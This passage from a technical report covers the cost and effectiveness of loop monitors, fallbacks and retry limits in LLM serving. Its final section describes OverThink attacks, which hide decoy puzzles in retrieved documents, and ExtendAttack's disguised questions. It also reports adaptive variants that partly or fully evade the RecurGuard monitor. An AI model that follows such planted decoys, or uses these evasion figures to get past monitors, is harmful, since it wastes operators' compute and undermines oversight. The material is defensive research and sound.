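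Wang, Zou and Min used each decoding method from the start of the run. They leave fallback after a detected loop to future work, so their results don't show how well beam search works as a second attempt. Anyone who tries it should also check that the settings reach the engine, because FastChat, the software they ran in front of vLLM, initially failed to pass them on.

### Falling back to another model

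No published study appears to measure how often a second language model completes a request after the first triggers a loop alarm. The available evidence is indirect and comes from running different models on the same inputs.

A modified model may loop where the original does not. *vSkipper* (2026) tested FlexiDepth, a model that skips some of its layers to save computation. It looped on about 2.2% of 500 grade-school mathematics prompts, while the unmodified model looped on none. An operator who serves a compressed or accelerated model can therefore consider the original as a fallback. The tendency to loop also depended on the prompt, but the affected prompts changed with the server's load and software, so repeating a request unchanged may sometimes work, though only by chance.

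Falling back to a smaller version of the same model can make looping worse. Zolkepli tested several versions of Whisper on 1,440 clips, each with a known number of spoken repetitions. In the worst 5% of clips, the turbo version, which has 4 decoder layers instead of 32, transcribed at least 18 times as many repetitions as the speaker said. The same cutoff was 1.0 times for the full large-v3 model, and 55 and 73 times for two versions adapted to Malay.

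*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared models on recordings with 30% of the audio masked. Repetition loops made up 86% of the text that Whisper-small wrongly inserted and 35% for Whisper-large-v3, but only 3% for Qwen3-1.7B, a model from another developer. Switching to another developer's model does not always prevent loops, however. IBM's Granite, which like the Qwen model uses a language model as its decoder, also produced many loops, which the study attributes to how strongly Granite compresses the audio.

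Language models also share weaknesses on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture, or if they are more accurate overall. These errors were on multiple-choice questions, so they only suggest that related models might also loop on the same prompts.

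A model that loops on 1% of all traffic may still loop on half of the requests that made the first model loop, so a low general loop rate is not enough to qualify it as a fallback. The operator should replay stored requests that made the first model loop through the candidate and measure the share that loop again.

Each prompt needs several replays because sampling is random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable design to study wrong answers. Every model answers each question five times, and the study compares all 25 pairs of answers from two models. To study loops instead, the operator would take the pairs in which the first model loops and count how often the second does too.

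### A low-priority queue or a refusal

After two or three failures, the operator can put the request in a queue that runs only when the server has spare capacity. This suits overnight jobs better than chats. Queuing alone does not stop the loop, so the operator also needs to change the model, settings or prompt.

A server can also demote a generation while it is running. *Autellix* (2025), a serving engine for agents (programs that make a series of model calls), moves a call to a lower-priority queue when it uses up its share of processing time. Demotion suits weak warnings, such as the early alarms that Duan and colleagues raised on a quarter to a third of healthy responses, because a healthy response can still finish after being demoted. But while a demoted generation waits, the server must either keep its cache in memory or recompute it later.

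In a simple system of this kind, every new call starts in the highest queue, so a looping request would regain top priority with each retry. Autellix avoids this by basing a call's priority on the history of the whole program. A server that reroutes loops can do the same by treating all attempts at a request as one job.

Requests in a low queue may wait forever if more urgent work keeps arriving. The agent scheduler *Astraea* (2025) moves a request from the lowest queue to the highest once it has waited too long relative to its processing time, and *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) raises a request's priority after two minutes by default. During an attack, such a rule could promote many looping requests together, ahead of healthy ones. *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2026) also promotes requests that have waited a long time but limits how often it does so,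 which would limit the harm. All three schedulers were designed for legitimate long requests and have not been tested on loops.

When even the low-priority queue is too long, the server has to refuse some requests. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) describes a scheduler that computes a severity score from the provider's load, the length of the queue and the slowest response times. When the score is above 0.45, the scheduler delays long requests. Above 0.65 it rejects the longest ones, and above 0.80 it rejects other long ones too. It never rejects short requests. A prompt that causes a loop may look short at first, so an operator using this scheme should reclassify the request as long after an alarm.

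### One attack request becomes eleven

The number of tokens that unlimited retries use depends on how often they loop. In the running example, suppose an attacker's prompt makes the first attempt loop and each retry loops with probability q. On average, q / (1 − q) retries fail before one succeeds. Each failed attempt uses 600 tokens and the successful one uses 400.

| Chance that a retry loops | Mean tokens, unlimited retries | Mean tokens, one retry | Requests completed with one retry |
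|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1,300 | 1,067 | 67% |
| 90% | 6,400 | 1,180 | 10% |
| 100% | no end | 1,200 | 0% |

If 33% of retries loop again, which is about the share of flagged segments that CAST's first repair failed to clear, limiting each request to one retry saves little and leaves a third of the requests for the next step. If 90% loop again, one attack request without the limit leads to an average of eleven generations and uses 6,400 tokens, over 50% more than the 4,096 used by a loop left to run. The limit reduces this to two generations and 1,180 tokens.

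The calculation assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. In practice, a prompt that has looped several times probably makes the model loop nearly every time, so later retries help even less. To enforce one limit across all layers of software, the operator can attach to the request a counter that each layer reads and increases.

### Repeated actions and an overloaded fallback

Restarting an agent can repeat actions it has already completed. If the first attempt sent an invoice and then looped while writing a summary, a new attempt may send the invoice again. The application should therefore record completed actions and give their results to the next attempt.

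It is safer to give each step of the task its own identifier and refuse to carry out a step twice than to compare the text of the tool calls, which is unreliable because another model may word the same invoice differently. If the application can't tell whether a payment went through, it should ask a person before trying again.

The fallback model can also become the target of the attack. Suppose it runs on a small server that processes 4 requests at a time, each at 25 tokens a second. If rerouted requests loop again and an alarm stops each one at token 600, the server can handle one every 6 seconds on average. A main service that receives 1.2 requests a second and reroutes 1% of them sends the fallback one about every 83 seconds. If an attack raises that share to 20%, one arrives about every 4 seconds, so the fallback's queue keeps growing and its regular users have to wait too.

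A more expensive fallback adds a financial risk. In the earlier price example, stopping a million loops at token 600 reduced their cost from about $6,100 to $900. If each then gets a 400-token answer from a model that charges $15 per million output tokens, the total rises to $6,900, more than the loops would have cost without any defence. The operator should therefore limit the number of rerouted requests running at once and the daily spending on them, and refuse further requests once either limit is reached.

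## What monitoring and intervention cost

A loop monitor has to check every response, and it sometimes stops a normal one by mistake. For most monitors, the checking takes little compute. False alarms can use more tokens than the monitor saves, especially where loops are rare.

### Text rules and compression checks

In the running example, a server with 16 batch places generates 50 tokens a second for each request. Each step takes 20 milliseconds and generates one token for every request, so at full load each token uses 1.25 ms of the accelerator's time.

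Text rules use almost none of this time because they run on the server's CPU. A rule that counts repeated strings looks up one string per token and increases its count. An exact-copy rule tests every pattern size. For sizes from 20 to 100 tokens, this takes little more than 81 comparisons per token in normal text, because most comparisons fail immediately. Storing 4,096 token IDs takes about 16 KB. The long windows that De Negri and colleagues needed for their repetition scores don't slow the check if the program keeps a running count of each string and only adds the newest string and drops the oldest.

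An entropy check needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The model already computes the scores used to calculate these probabilities, but De Negri and colleagues calculate entropy at temperature 1 and before top-p sampling removes any candidates. A server that samples with other settings therefore has to make another pass over the vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries for Llama 3.1.

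The available evidence on the overhead of compression checks is a complexity analysis. Xu and colleagues call LoopGuard's overhead negligible because its variety and novelty checks go through at most 256 recent tokens at each step, and the compressor runs only once every few steps. This analysis describes how the work grows but leaves out constant factors, and a compressor does much more work per token than a counter. A rough estimate still supports the claim. The window holds about 1 KB of text, and common compressors process tens of megabytes a second on one processor core, so a check should take tens of microseconds. Even if the server ran a 50-microsecond check after each of the 800 tokens it generates per second, the checks would occupy 4% of one core.

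### Frozen and adapted probes

A frozen probe computes one weighted sum over the activations of a single layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself. De Negri and colleagues describe the frozen probe as free because it needs no extra pass through the model. They infer this from its design, and the arithmetic supports it. The probe does require engineering work, since the serving engine has to make the activations available. The engine should compute the score on the accelerator and pass on only that number, because copying the layer's activations to another process would move 8 KB per token.

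An adapted probe, which adds trained components to the layers below it, takes much more compute. The answer must still come from the unchanged model, so the server has to run those layers a second time. All three models in the PREWARN study have 32 layers. The table shows how many of those layers the best adapted probe runs again, and how often each kind of probe raised its first alarm before the onset at a false-alarm budget of 5%.

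| Model | Layers run again | Early first alarms, frozen | Early first alarms, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 31 (97%) | 66% | 72% |
| Llama | 7 (22%) | 59% | 58% |
| Mistral | 12 (38%) | 26% | 39% |

On Llama, the second pass did not raise the share of early first alarms. It moved the median first alarm from 144 to 179 tokens before the onset that Claude Sonnet 5 marked, before human review, but this gain is smaller than the adapted probe's variation between training runs. On Mistral, the second pass moved the median alarm from 108 to 44 tokens after the onset. If 1% of requests loop, an alarm 64 tokens earlier saves an average of 0.64 tokens per request, while running 12 layers again for a 400-token reply takes about as much compute as generating 150 more tokens.

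The server can reduce this overhead by waiting until it has, say, 32 new tokens and running them through the adapted layers in parallel, as it does with the prompt. It then reads the weights once for all 32, but the alarm may come 0.64 seconds later. The adapted layers also produce their own keys and values, so the probe needs a second KV cache. For Llama's seven adapted layers, this adds 22% to the memory per token.

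### Sentence encoders

*RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026) describes a monitor for attacks that distract a model with an unrelated task. The monitor tracks the meaning of a reasoning trace by splitting it into 64-word chunks and using a separate small encoder model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each chunk into a vector of 384 numbers. It then compares each vector with the user's question and with earlier chunks.

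This encoder has about 22 million parameters, so processing text takes roughly 0.3% of the arithmetic that an 8-billion-parameter model needs to generate it. If a 64-word chunk is about 85 tokens, a full batch in the running example produces nine or ten chunks a second. Each chunk's vector takes 1.5 KB, or about 72 KB in total for a loop that runs to the cap. Aziz and Kibria also judge the memory to be small compared with the language model's.

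The encoder's delay is a bigger drawback than its computation. The monitor ignores the first two chunks of a trace and then requires three suspicious chunks in a row, so it can't raise an alarm until after 320 words, or about 430 tokens. On detected attacks of one type, stopping early saved about 92% of an average output of 8,155 tokens, which implies a typical stop near token 650. Because chunks are measured in words, a long run of digits or emoji without spaces may never fill one.

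### RecurrentDetector's 0.36 milliseconds

Yu and colleagues measured an average "inference time" of 0.36 ms for RecurrentDetector, which compares activation patterns across all layers. They compare this with the 14 to 25 ms that GPT-4o takes per token, a figure they derived from speeds of 40 to 70 tokens a second reported on a developer forum. But RecurrentDetector cannot run on GPT-4o. The paper does not report how fast the six open models run on the same four Titan RTX cards with and without the detector, which would be the useful comparison.

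The paper also doesn't specify what the 0.36 ms covers. It could cover only the small neural network that makes the decision, or also recording the activations, comparing tokens and sorting the similarities. The network has 120 inputs and only about 9,000 weights. The comparison step handles far more data, so a time for the network alone would leave out most of the work.

If checking one request takes 0.36 ms in total, it adds 1.8% to a 20 ms step. Checking 16 requests one after another would take 5.8 ms, or 29% of the step, so the server should check them together. Either way, the checks would barely slow most chat replies, because the detector first runs at token 400. Recording the activations, however, has to start at the first token.

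Memory is the larger concern. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each in the parts that RecurrentDetector reads. At one bit per neuron, with 1 KB as 1,024 bytes:

32 × 14,336 = 458,752 bits = 57,344 bytes = 56 KB per token

The model's KV cache takes 128 KB per token at 16 bits per number, so keeping every activation pattern, at 56 KB per token, adds 44%. When a request reaches the output cap, its patterns fill 224 MB, and those of 16 such requests fill 3.5 GB. Many programming libraries use a whole byte for each yes-or-no value, which would raise the patterns to 448 KB per token, 3.5 times the KV cache, and make the memory shortage much worse even if the detector was installed to protect memory.

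The comparisons also become slower as the output grows. At token 4,096, comparing the newest pattern with the 4,095 others means reading 224 MB. An accelerator that reads a terabyte a second needs about 0.23 ms for this, or nearly 2 ms if each value takes a byte instead of a bit. Keeping patterns only for the latest 600 tokens would limit the memory to 33 MB per request. Recording a random 1% of the neurons, about 4,600, would reduce it further and should still be enough to tell a similarity of 0.85 from one of 0.95. Either change would require retraining and testing the detector.

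### Pruning the cache

LoopGuard changes the cache only after an alarm, so responses that trigger no alarm incur only the monitoring overhead. Xu and colleagues state that the overhead of an intervention grows with the number of entries kept, and that it needs no further pass through the model. LoopGuard keeps at most 1,024 entries, which would take up 128 MB for Llama 3 8B. Copying them at a terabyte a second takes roughly 0.3 ms, so the average of 4.8 interventions per response on loop-inducing prompts adds less than 2 ms. Later steps become slightly faster because the model has less cache to read. An engine that stores its cache in fixed blocks may need longer to rearrange the entries.

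Generating the text before and after the intervention takes far more time than the pruning itself. Most of LoopGuard's interventions came between tokens 800 and 1,300, and the repaired responses averaged 1,326 to 1,457 tokens. In the running example, stopping at token 600 and retrying successfully uses 1,000 tokens. The prompts differ too much to compare these figures directly, but an operator should judge pruning by the total length of the repaired response.

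| Method | Extra work | Extra memory per request | Evidence on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules | A few lookups or comparisons per token | Tens of KB | Estimate from operation counts |
| Compression check | Compressing 256 tokens every few steps | About 1 KB of text | Complexity claim |
| Frozen probe | One weighted sum per token | Almost none | Claim from the design |
| Adapted probe | 22 to 97% of the layers again | A second KV cache for those layers | Claim from the design |
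| Sentence encoder | One small-model pass per 64 words | 1.5 KB per chunk | Estimate from model size |
| RecurrentDetector | Comparing each token with all others | 56 KB per token | 0.36 ms measured, scope unclear |
| Cache pruning | Copying up to 1,024 entries after an alarm | Temporary copy | Complexity claim |

### Net savings per request

Whether a monitor saves tokens overall depends mainly on how many requests loop and how often it stops healthy replies. Suppose it catches every loop at token 600, and each alarm leads to one successful retry of 400 tokens. Suppose also that a false alarm comes at the very end of a healthy reply, so the server discards all 400 tokens. The average number of tokens saved per request is then:

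saving = p × (C − a − r) − (1 − p) × f × d

Here p is the share of requests that loop, C the output cap, a the position of the alarm and r the length of the retry. The false-alarm rate is f, and d is the number of healthy tokens discarded. With the figures from the running example, this becomes:

saving = 3,096 × p − 400 × f × (1 − p)

If 1% of 1,000 requests loop and the false-alarm rate is 5%, stopping the 10 loops saves 30,960 tokens. The 990 healthy requests produce 49.5 false alarms on average, which waste 19,800 tokens. The net saving is 11,160 tokens, or about 11 per request.

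| Requests that loop | Net tokens saved per request | Break-even false-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −17 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 1% | 11 | 7.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 292 | 86% | 69% |

The last column also assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%. When 1% of requests loop, only about one in six alarms is correct, but the monitor still saves tokens because one correct alarm saves as many tokens as 7.7 false alarms waste. It breaks even when about 11% of its alarms are correct. At the earlier price of $1.50 per million output tokens, the monitor would save about $17 out of a $655 bill for a million requests at a 1% loop rate. It would save $437 out of $1,154 at a 10% loop rate, but add $25 to the bill at 0.1%.

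This effect is hard to see in test sets with many loops. In the data Yu and colleagues collected, 35% of prompts triggered loops. With their average recall of 83% and false-alarm rate of 2.59%, about 95% of alarms would be correct in such a mixture. With the same detector, 24% of alarms would be correct in traffic with 1% loops, and only 3% in traffic with 0.1% loops.

The loop rate can vary widely even for one model. In the PREWARN study, Apertus looped on 3.2% of the main test responses but on 0.2% of the responses to competitive programming and medical questions. At a 0.2% loop rate, the probes break even at a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. Their false-alarm rate fell below 1% on those questions, so they would still have saved tokens, but only because false alarms happened to become rarer along with loops.

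### What the formula leaves out

The calculation overstates the waste from false alarms in chat, since an alarm halfway through a reply wastes only half of it, which doubles the break-even rate. For services with long answers, it understates the waste. If the healthy replies that trigger alarms average 1,000 tokens, the break-even rate when 1% of replies loop falls from 7.8% to 3.1%. A retry may also trigger the same false alarm. If the user wants a repetitive table, the retry will produce another one, so the server should use a less sensitive rule for retries.

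The monitor must also use less compute than it saves. At a 1% loop rate, even a perfect monitor saves only 31 tokens per request on average, so it must not slow generation by more than about 7.6%. At a 0.1% loop rate, the limit is 0.8%. An adapted probe that reruns a fifth of the layers for each token exceeds both limits, while a text rule or a frozen probe should stay well below them.

Counting tokens understates the monitor's benefit when cache memory is the bottleneck. Cache use over time grows with the square of the length, so if we ignore the prompt, one correct alarm saves as much cache use as about 100 false alarms waste. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor reduces total cache use by about 5% when 0.1% of requests loop, even though it increases the number of tokens. When 1% of requests loop, it reduces cache use by 47%. A long prompt reduces this advantage because the server must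 also keep the prompt's cache during every retry. With a 1,000-token prompt, one correct alarm offsets about 23 false ones.

### Thresholds that change with the load

Lowering the monitor's alarm threshold as the queue grows, so that it reacts sooner when the server is busy, can make an overload worse. Suppose 1.9 requests arrive per second, 0.1% of them loop, and the server can generate 800 tokens a second. Without a monitor, the traffic needs 767 tokens a second. A false-alarm rate of 5% raises this to 799. If the threshold is then lowered because of the high load and the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, the traffic needs 837 tokens a second, more than the server can generate. The queue then grows, which would lower the threshold again.

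The alarm threshold should depend on how often requests loop. On Llama, allowing false alarms on 5% of healthy responses instead of 1% moved the frozen probe's median alarm from 250 tokens after the loop's onset to 137 tokens before it, a gain of 387 tokens per loop. The additional false alarms waste up to 16 tokens per healthy request. If the medians are typical, the 1% setting saves more tokens when fewer than about 4% of requests loop, and the 5% setting saves more above that. De Negri and colleagues released their probes with thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so an operator can switch between tested values during an attack.

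The server can estimate the loop rate from the share of requests that raise an alarm. If the monitor catches nearly all loops:

p ≈ (A − f) / (1 − f)

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm share (the share of requests that trigger an alarm) of 14.5% suggests that 10% of requests loop. Low loop rates are harder to estimate. The alarm share is 5.1% when 0.1% of requests loop and 5.95% when 1% do, and a sample of 1,000 requests is too small to distinguish the two reliably. A sample of about 10,000 would be large enough, but collecting it takes more than two hours at 1.2 requests a second. A change in traffic can also raise the alarm share without more loops, for example when a customer starts to request long tables.

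If the monitor's threshold adapts for all users at once, an attacker can make it more sensitive by triggering many loops, and it will then interrupt more healthy replies to other users. The operator should therefore cap the false-alarm rate and, where possible, apply the more sensitive threshold only to the accounts or request types in which loops have become more common.

### What to record

For each alarm, the log should record the score, threshold, token position, output type, load and action taken. It should also record the number of discarded tokens, the length of each retry and why the final attempt ended. The operator can then replace the assumed values in the savings formula with measured ones.

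If the server stops every flagged response, the operator cannot tell from the log whether an alarm was right. The operator can instead let a random 2% of flagged responses continue and see which ones end normally. At a 1% loop rate, this adds an average of about 0.6 tokens per request. The operator can also use this sample to tell a rise in the false-alarm rate from a rise in loops.

The log should record the type of output because false-alarm rates can differ widely between tasks. Aziz and Kibria found that a compression check flagged 27% of healthy code answers, 2% of the summaries and none of the mathematics answers. At a 1% loop rate, stopping 27% of healthy replies would waste a net 76 tokens per request. A length limit based on short question-answering replies flagged 69% of the code. An encoder check that compared finished outputs with the user's request flagged 89% of the summaries,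 because a summary resembles the article more than the instruction to summarise it.

Token counts do not measure answer quality. Suppose the normal settings answer 80% of questions correctly and the retry settings 70%. Among 1,000 requests with 10 loops and 50 false alarms, retrying the 50 healthy requests loses 5 correct answers. If loops occur mostly on difficult questions and only 4 of the 10 looping requests succeed on retry, the service gives one fewer correct answer than it would without the monitor, even though it saves 11 tokens per request.

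To notice this, the operator needs to measure correctness on the requests that raised an alarm, such as whether code passes its tests, whether structured output contains all required fields, or whether the user asks for a new answer. The operator should also record waiting times in the same log, because in the running example a user waits 16 seconds instead of 8 when the monitor discards a healthy reply.

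## When an attack does not repeat itself word for word

An attacker can use up a reasoning model's token budget without making it repeat any text. For example, the attacker can hide a long, irrelevant task in the material the model reads, so that the model works on it before answering the user. The reasoning trace may return to the same ideas in new words, which a rule that looks for exact copies won't detect.

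### Irrelevant tasks and disguised questions

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on applications that read external web pages, documents or code. The attacker places a time-consuming puzzle, called a decoy, in one of these sources. The model solves the puzzle in its reasoning trace and then answers the user's question, usually as well as it would have without the attack. In a test on 100 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's o1 used about 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of 160. Its answers were still all correct and about 40 tokens long, so the user would notice only a longer wait.

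*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disguises part of the question itself instead of adding a separate puzzle, so the model has to decode that part before it can answer. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this raised the mean output of OpenAI's o3 from 769 to 2,153 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 97.6%.

A decoy's effect depends strongly on the model. In the same experiment, the OverThink decoy raised o3's output to only 951 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues found that o3 can recognise the decoy as irrelevant and ignore it. The same decoy tripled QwQ-32B's output and cut its accuracy from 97.0% to 73.8%. Newer models are not reliably more resistant. Kumar and colleagues measured about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

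Content filters miss these attacks because a puzzle is harmless in itself. Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts for harmful content, flagged none of the 50 OverThink prompts that Aziz and Kibria gave it.

A loop detector may not recognise the resulting trace either. In *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues had people label the faulty steps in 200 OverThink traces. The annotators classed 74.5% of the errors as misreadings of the question and 25% as drift away from it, so almost none were classed as loops.

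### RecurGuard's three signals

RecurGuard, Aziz and Kibria's monitor, compares 64-word chunks of the trace by meaning instead of wording. Its encoder turns each chunk into a vector, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts, written sim below, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

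For each chunk t, with embedding e(t), RecurGuard computes three signals. The embedding of the user's question is q, and the window is the 20 chunks before t, or all earlier chunks if there are fewer than 20.

Recurrence(t) = share of chunks i in the window with sim(e(t), e(i)) > 0.70

Growth(t) = D(window and chunk t) − D(window)

Progress(t) = sim(e(t), q) − highest sim(e(t), e(i)) over all earlier chunks i

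D is the average distance between all pairs of vectors in a set. High recurrence means the model has returned to a subject it already covered. Growth near or below zero means the chunk adds little new content. Strongly negative progress means the chunk is much closer to something the model already wrote than to the question.

A chunk is anomalous if recurrence is above 0.20, growth is below 0.01 and progress is below −0.738. RecurGuard stops the generation after three anomalous chunks in a row, and a single normal chunk resets the count.

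### One chunk worked through

As an invented example, suppose a user asks when a museum opened, and the fifth chunk of the trace is about a number puzzle. That chunk's similarity is 0.35, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.91 to the four earlier chunks, and 0.10 to the question.

Three of the four earlier chunks are above 0.70, so recurrence is 3/4, or 0.75. Progress is 0.10 − 0.91 = −0.81.

Growth requires distances. Embeddings have length 1, so the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2 × sim). The new chunk is therefore 1.14, 0.66, 0.55 and 0.42 away from the earlier ones, a total of 2.77. If the six distances among the earlier chunks average 0.80, the average over all ten is:

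(6 × 0.80 + 2.77) / 10 = 0.76

Growth is 0.76 − 0.80 = −0.04. All three signals have crossed their thresholds, so the chunk is anomalous. If the next two chunks are also anomalous, RecurGuard stops the generation after chunk 7, at 448 words. That is about 600 tokens, or 12 seconds at the speed of the running example.

The progress signal subtracts a chunk's highest similarity to earlier chunks from its similarity to the instruction, which helps avoid false alarms on legitimate summaries. A chunk of a legitimate summary may also have a similarity of only 0.10 to the short instruction "Summarise this article". But if it covers a new part of the article, its highest similarity to earlier chunks might be 0.55. Progress is then 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45, well above the alarm threshold.

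### Detection rates and false alarms

Aziz and Kibria ran their main tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DS-R1-Qwen-7B), the model Xie and colleagues used to test Word Salad Chopper. OverThink raised its mean output from 357 to 8,155 tokens, a token amplification of 22.8×. Another model in the study averaged 8,192 tokens under attack and never finished an answer, so the output cap was probably 8,192 tokens, and the test could not have measured an amplification much above 22.8×. Unlike o1, DS-R1-Qwen-7B usually got stuck on the puzzle, and 98% of the attacked requests ended without a usable answer.

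The table compares RecurGuard with simpler checks. It covers 100 OverThink attacks, 50 ExtendAttack cases, 100 normal coding requests from HumanEval, and 100 normal requests for news summaries.

| Check | OverThink detected | ExtendAttack detected | False alarms on code | False alarms on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecurGuard | 99% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| Token budget | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
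| Unusual length | 100% | 100% | 80% | 1% |
| Compression | 100% | 96% | 27% | 2% |
| Missing answer | 98% | 92% | 17% | 0% |
| Final output compared with question | 100% | 96% | 1% | 89% |

RecurGuard also raised no false alarms on 100 grade-school mathematics problems or on 150 SQuAD questions that Aziz and Kibria had kept out of calibration. With 150 questions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The evidence is weaker for the other tasks, because they used 30 of the 100 requests in each to set thresholds that gave no false alarms on those 30. The one false alarm on code must therefore have come from the other 70. For mathematics and summaries, zero false alarms in 70 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

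The token budget flags any output longer than 99% of the normal outputs used to calibrate it. Those outputs were short answers to factual questions, while RecurGuard's calibration set included code, which gave RecurGuard an advantage here. A separate length limit for code might do much better, and a token budget may be enough for an operator whose application handles only short questions.

The compression check detected nearly all the attacks, so the traces contained a lot of repetitive text. A rule that looks for exact copies might have caught some of the attacks, but the comparison did not include one.

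### Whether RecurGuard needs all three signals

Aziz and Kibria also tested each signal alone and in pairs on the OverThink attacks. Progress alone detected 99% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on the 150 SQuAD questions, matching the full monitor. Recurrence alone detected every attack but flagged 4.7% of the normal responses, and growth alone flagged 5.3%.

This test gives no evidence that the other two signals are necessary. RecurGuard requires all three to raise an alarm, so adding a signal can only remove alarms. That helps only if the alarms removed are false, and the progress signal alone raised no false alarms on these questions. The other two signals might help on code or long proofs, but an operator could start with progress alone and add them if false alarms occur.

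Part of the overlap follows from the formulas. A chunk's progress can fall below −0.738 only if its similarity to some earlier chunk is above 0.738, unless its similarity to the question is negative. That earlier chunk also counts towards recurrence. Up to the fifth chunk, one such match raises recurrence above 0.20, so the recurrence condition adds nothing to the progress condition.

### Attacks adapted to the monitor

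Two further attacks, each tested with 100 requests to DS-R1-Qwen-7B, were designed to evade both RecurGuard and the check on the final output. In the first, RecurGuard detected 21% of the requests and the output check detected 38%, while about half evaded both. This attack had an amplification of 11.9×. The second evaded both monitors every time, but its amplification was only 2.2×, compared with 22.8× for the original OverThink attack.

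The partial evasion is the bigger problem for an operator. The table's last column estimates how much amplification remains with RecurGuard running, assuming it stops every detected attack near token 650, as it typically did with OverThink.

| Attack | Without a monitor | Detected by RecurGuard | With RecurGuard (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | 22.8× | 99% | 2.0× |
| Partial evasion | 11.9× | 21% | 9.8× |
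| Full evasion | 2.2× | 0% | 2.2× |

By this estimate, full evasion costs the operator only slightly more than an ordinary OverThink attack that RecurGuard stops, while partial evasion costs almost five times as much.

The two length checks detected 94% and 99% of the partially evading attacks, because the outputs were still long, but only 3% and 10% of the fully evading attacks. The checks flag too much normal code to justify stopping responses outright, but a server could use them to move long responses to a low-priority queue.

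Aziz and Kibria ran the adaptive tests on only one model. They also did not test attackers who know the monitor's internals and optimise their text against its encoder, so detection rates may be lower against such attackers.

### A second language model as judge

Wang, Zhou and colleagues use a language model to monitor the reasoning model. After each reasoning step, marked by a blank line, the monitor reads the question and the trace so far and checks whether the newest step contains one of nine kinds of error, including loops and drift away from the question. If it finds one, generation stops.

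In a test on 100 commonsense questions with GPT-4o as the judge, OverThink's amplification fell from 3.39× to 0.67× on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 29.74× to 0.26× on Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Values below 1 mean that attacked requests used fewer tokens than normal ones, because the judge ended them before the model could answer.

The reported false-alarm rate of 1.04% (2 of 193 traces) comes from a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and all 193 traces were free of errors. In practice, a model often makes a mistake and corrects it a few steps later, and this monitor is designed to stop the response at the mistake. It may therefore interrupt useful responses much more often than 1% of the time.

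The judge also has to reread the trace so far at every step. If each step has 50 tokens, the judge reads 1,800 tokens over 8 calls for a 400-token trace and 162,000 tokens over 80 calls for a 4,000-token trace, plus its instructions on each call. Caching the text it has already read would save much of the computation, but RecurGuard's small encoder reads each chunk only once.

In one case, the judge increased the response time from 41.9 to 50.1 seconds. The reasoning model looped without producing a blank line, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step. RecurGuard would not have had this problem, because it counts words. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest limiting the tokens in each step. They claim in the abstract that the monitor withstands adaptive attacks, but in the discussion they leave such attacks to further study.

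A judge that checks only logic would miss many of these attacks. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a step-by-step checker of this kind and excludes token exhaustion from its scope, because redundant reasoning can be logically valid, as in a correct solution to an irrelevant puzzle. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes a monitor called RADAR, which tracks how the model's attention moves between the prompt and the generated text and assigns the reasoning to one of four states. Only operators with access to the model's attention values could use it.

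### Hidden and summarised reasoning

A company that calls another firm's model often can't read the reasoning trace, even though it pays for those tokens. Kumar and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the raw reasoning, partly because others could use it to train competing models. The provider can still monitor the trace, but its customers have to rely on what the interface returns.

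RecurGuard works poorly when it has only a summary of the trace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returns such a summary, and RecurGuard detected only 5 of 30 OverThink attacks on it, even though the attacks increased the output 21.3 times. Aziz and Kibria attribute this to the summarising, which removes much of the repetition between chunks. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no reasoning text, so RecurGuard had nothing to examine. Three attacks on that model cost about $0.40 each, compared with $0.0023 for a normal request.

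For such cases, Aziz and Kibria built an output-side companion, the Query Drift Monitor. It divides the final output into chunks of 80 words and averages their similarity to the question:

score = (sim(y(1), q) + … + sim(y(M), q)) / M

Here y(1) to y(M) are the embeddings of the output's M chunks. A score below 0.318 raises an alarm. The monitor flagged all 30 attacked responses from Sonnet 4.5 and none of the 30 normal ones. It also flagged all three attacked responses from Opus 4.7, but those contained no answer, and an empty output scores 0 by definition. The simple check for a missing answer would have caught them too.

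The output check works only if the attack changes the answer. When o1 solved the decoy and then answered the SQuAD questions correctly, its output contained nothing unusual, so only the bill and the response time could reveal the attack. To avoid false alarms on summaries, Aziz and Kibria suggest comparing a summary with the article instead of with the instruction. This may weaken the check when the article contains the decoy.

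The output check runs after the model has used the tokens, but the operator can still withhold an off-topic answer and prevent an automatic retry, which would process the same decoy again. If several flagged requests used the same web page or document, the operator can block that source to protect later requests.

An outside operator can also rewrite retrieved text before the model reads it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on reasoning problems that took about 540 reasoning tokens without an attack and 3,710 with one. After another language model paraphrased the text, the attacked requests took only 250 tokens, though a version of the attack tailored to the document still took 820. Accuracy was 50% and 40% in these two cases, compared with 60% for normal requests. The sample was probably small, because all the reported accuracies are multiples of 10%. An operator who tries paraphrasing should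 also measure its effect on normal requests, because every retrieved document would be paraphrased.

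## Combining loop monitoring with other limits on resource use

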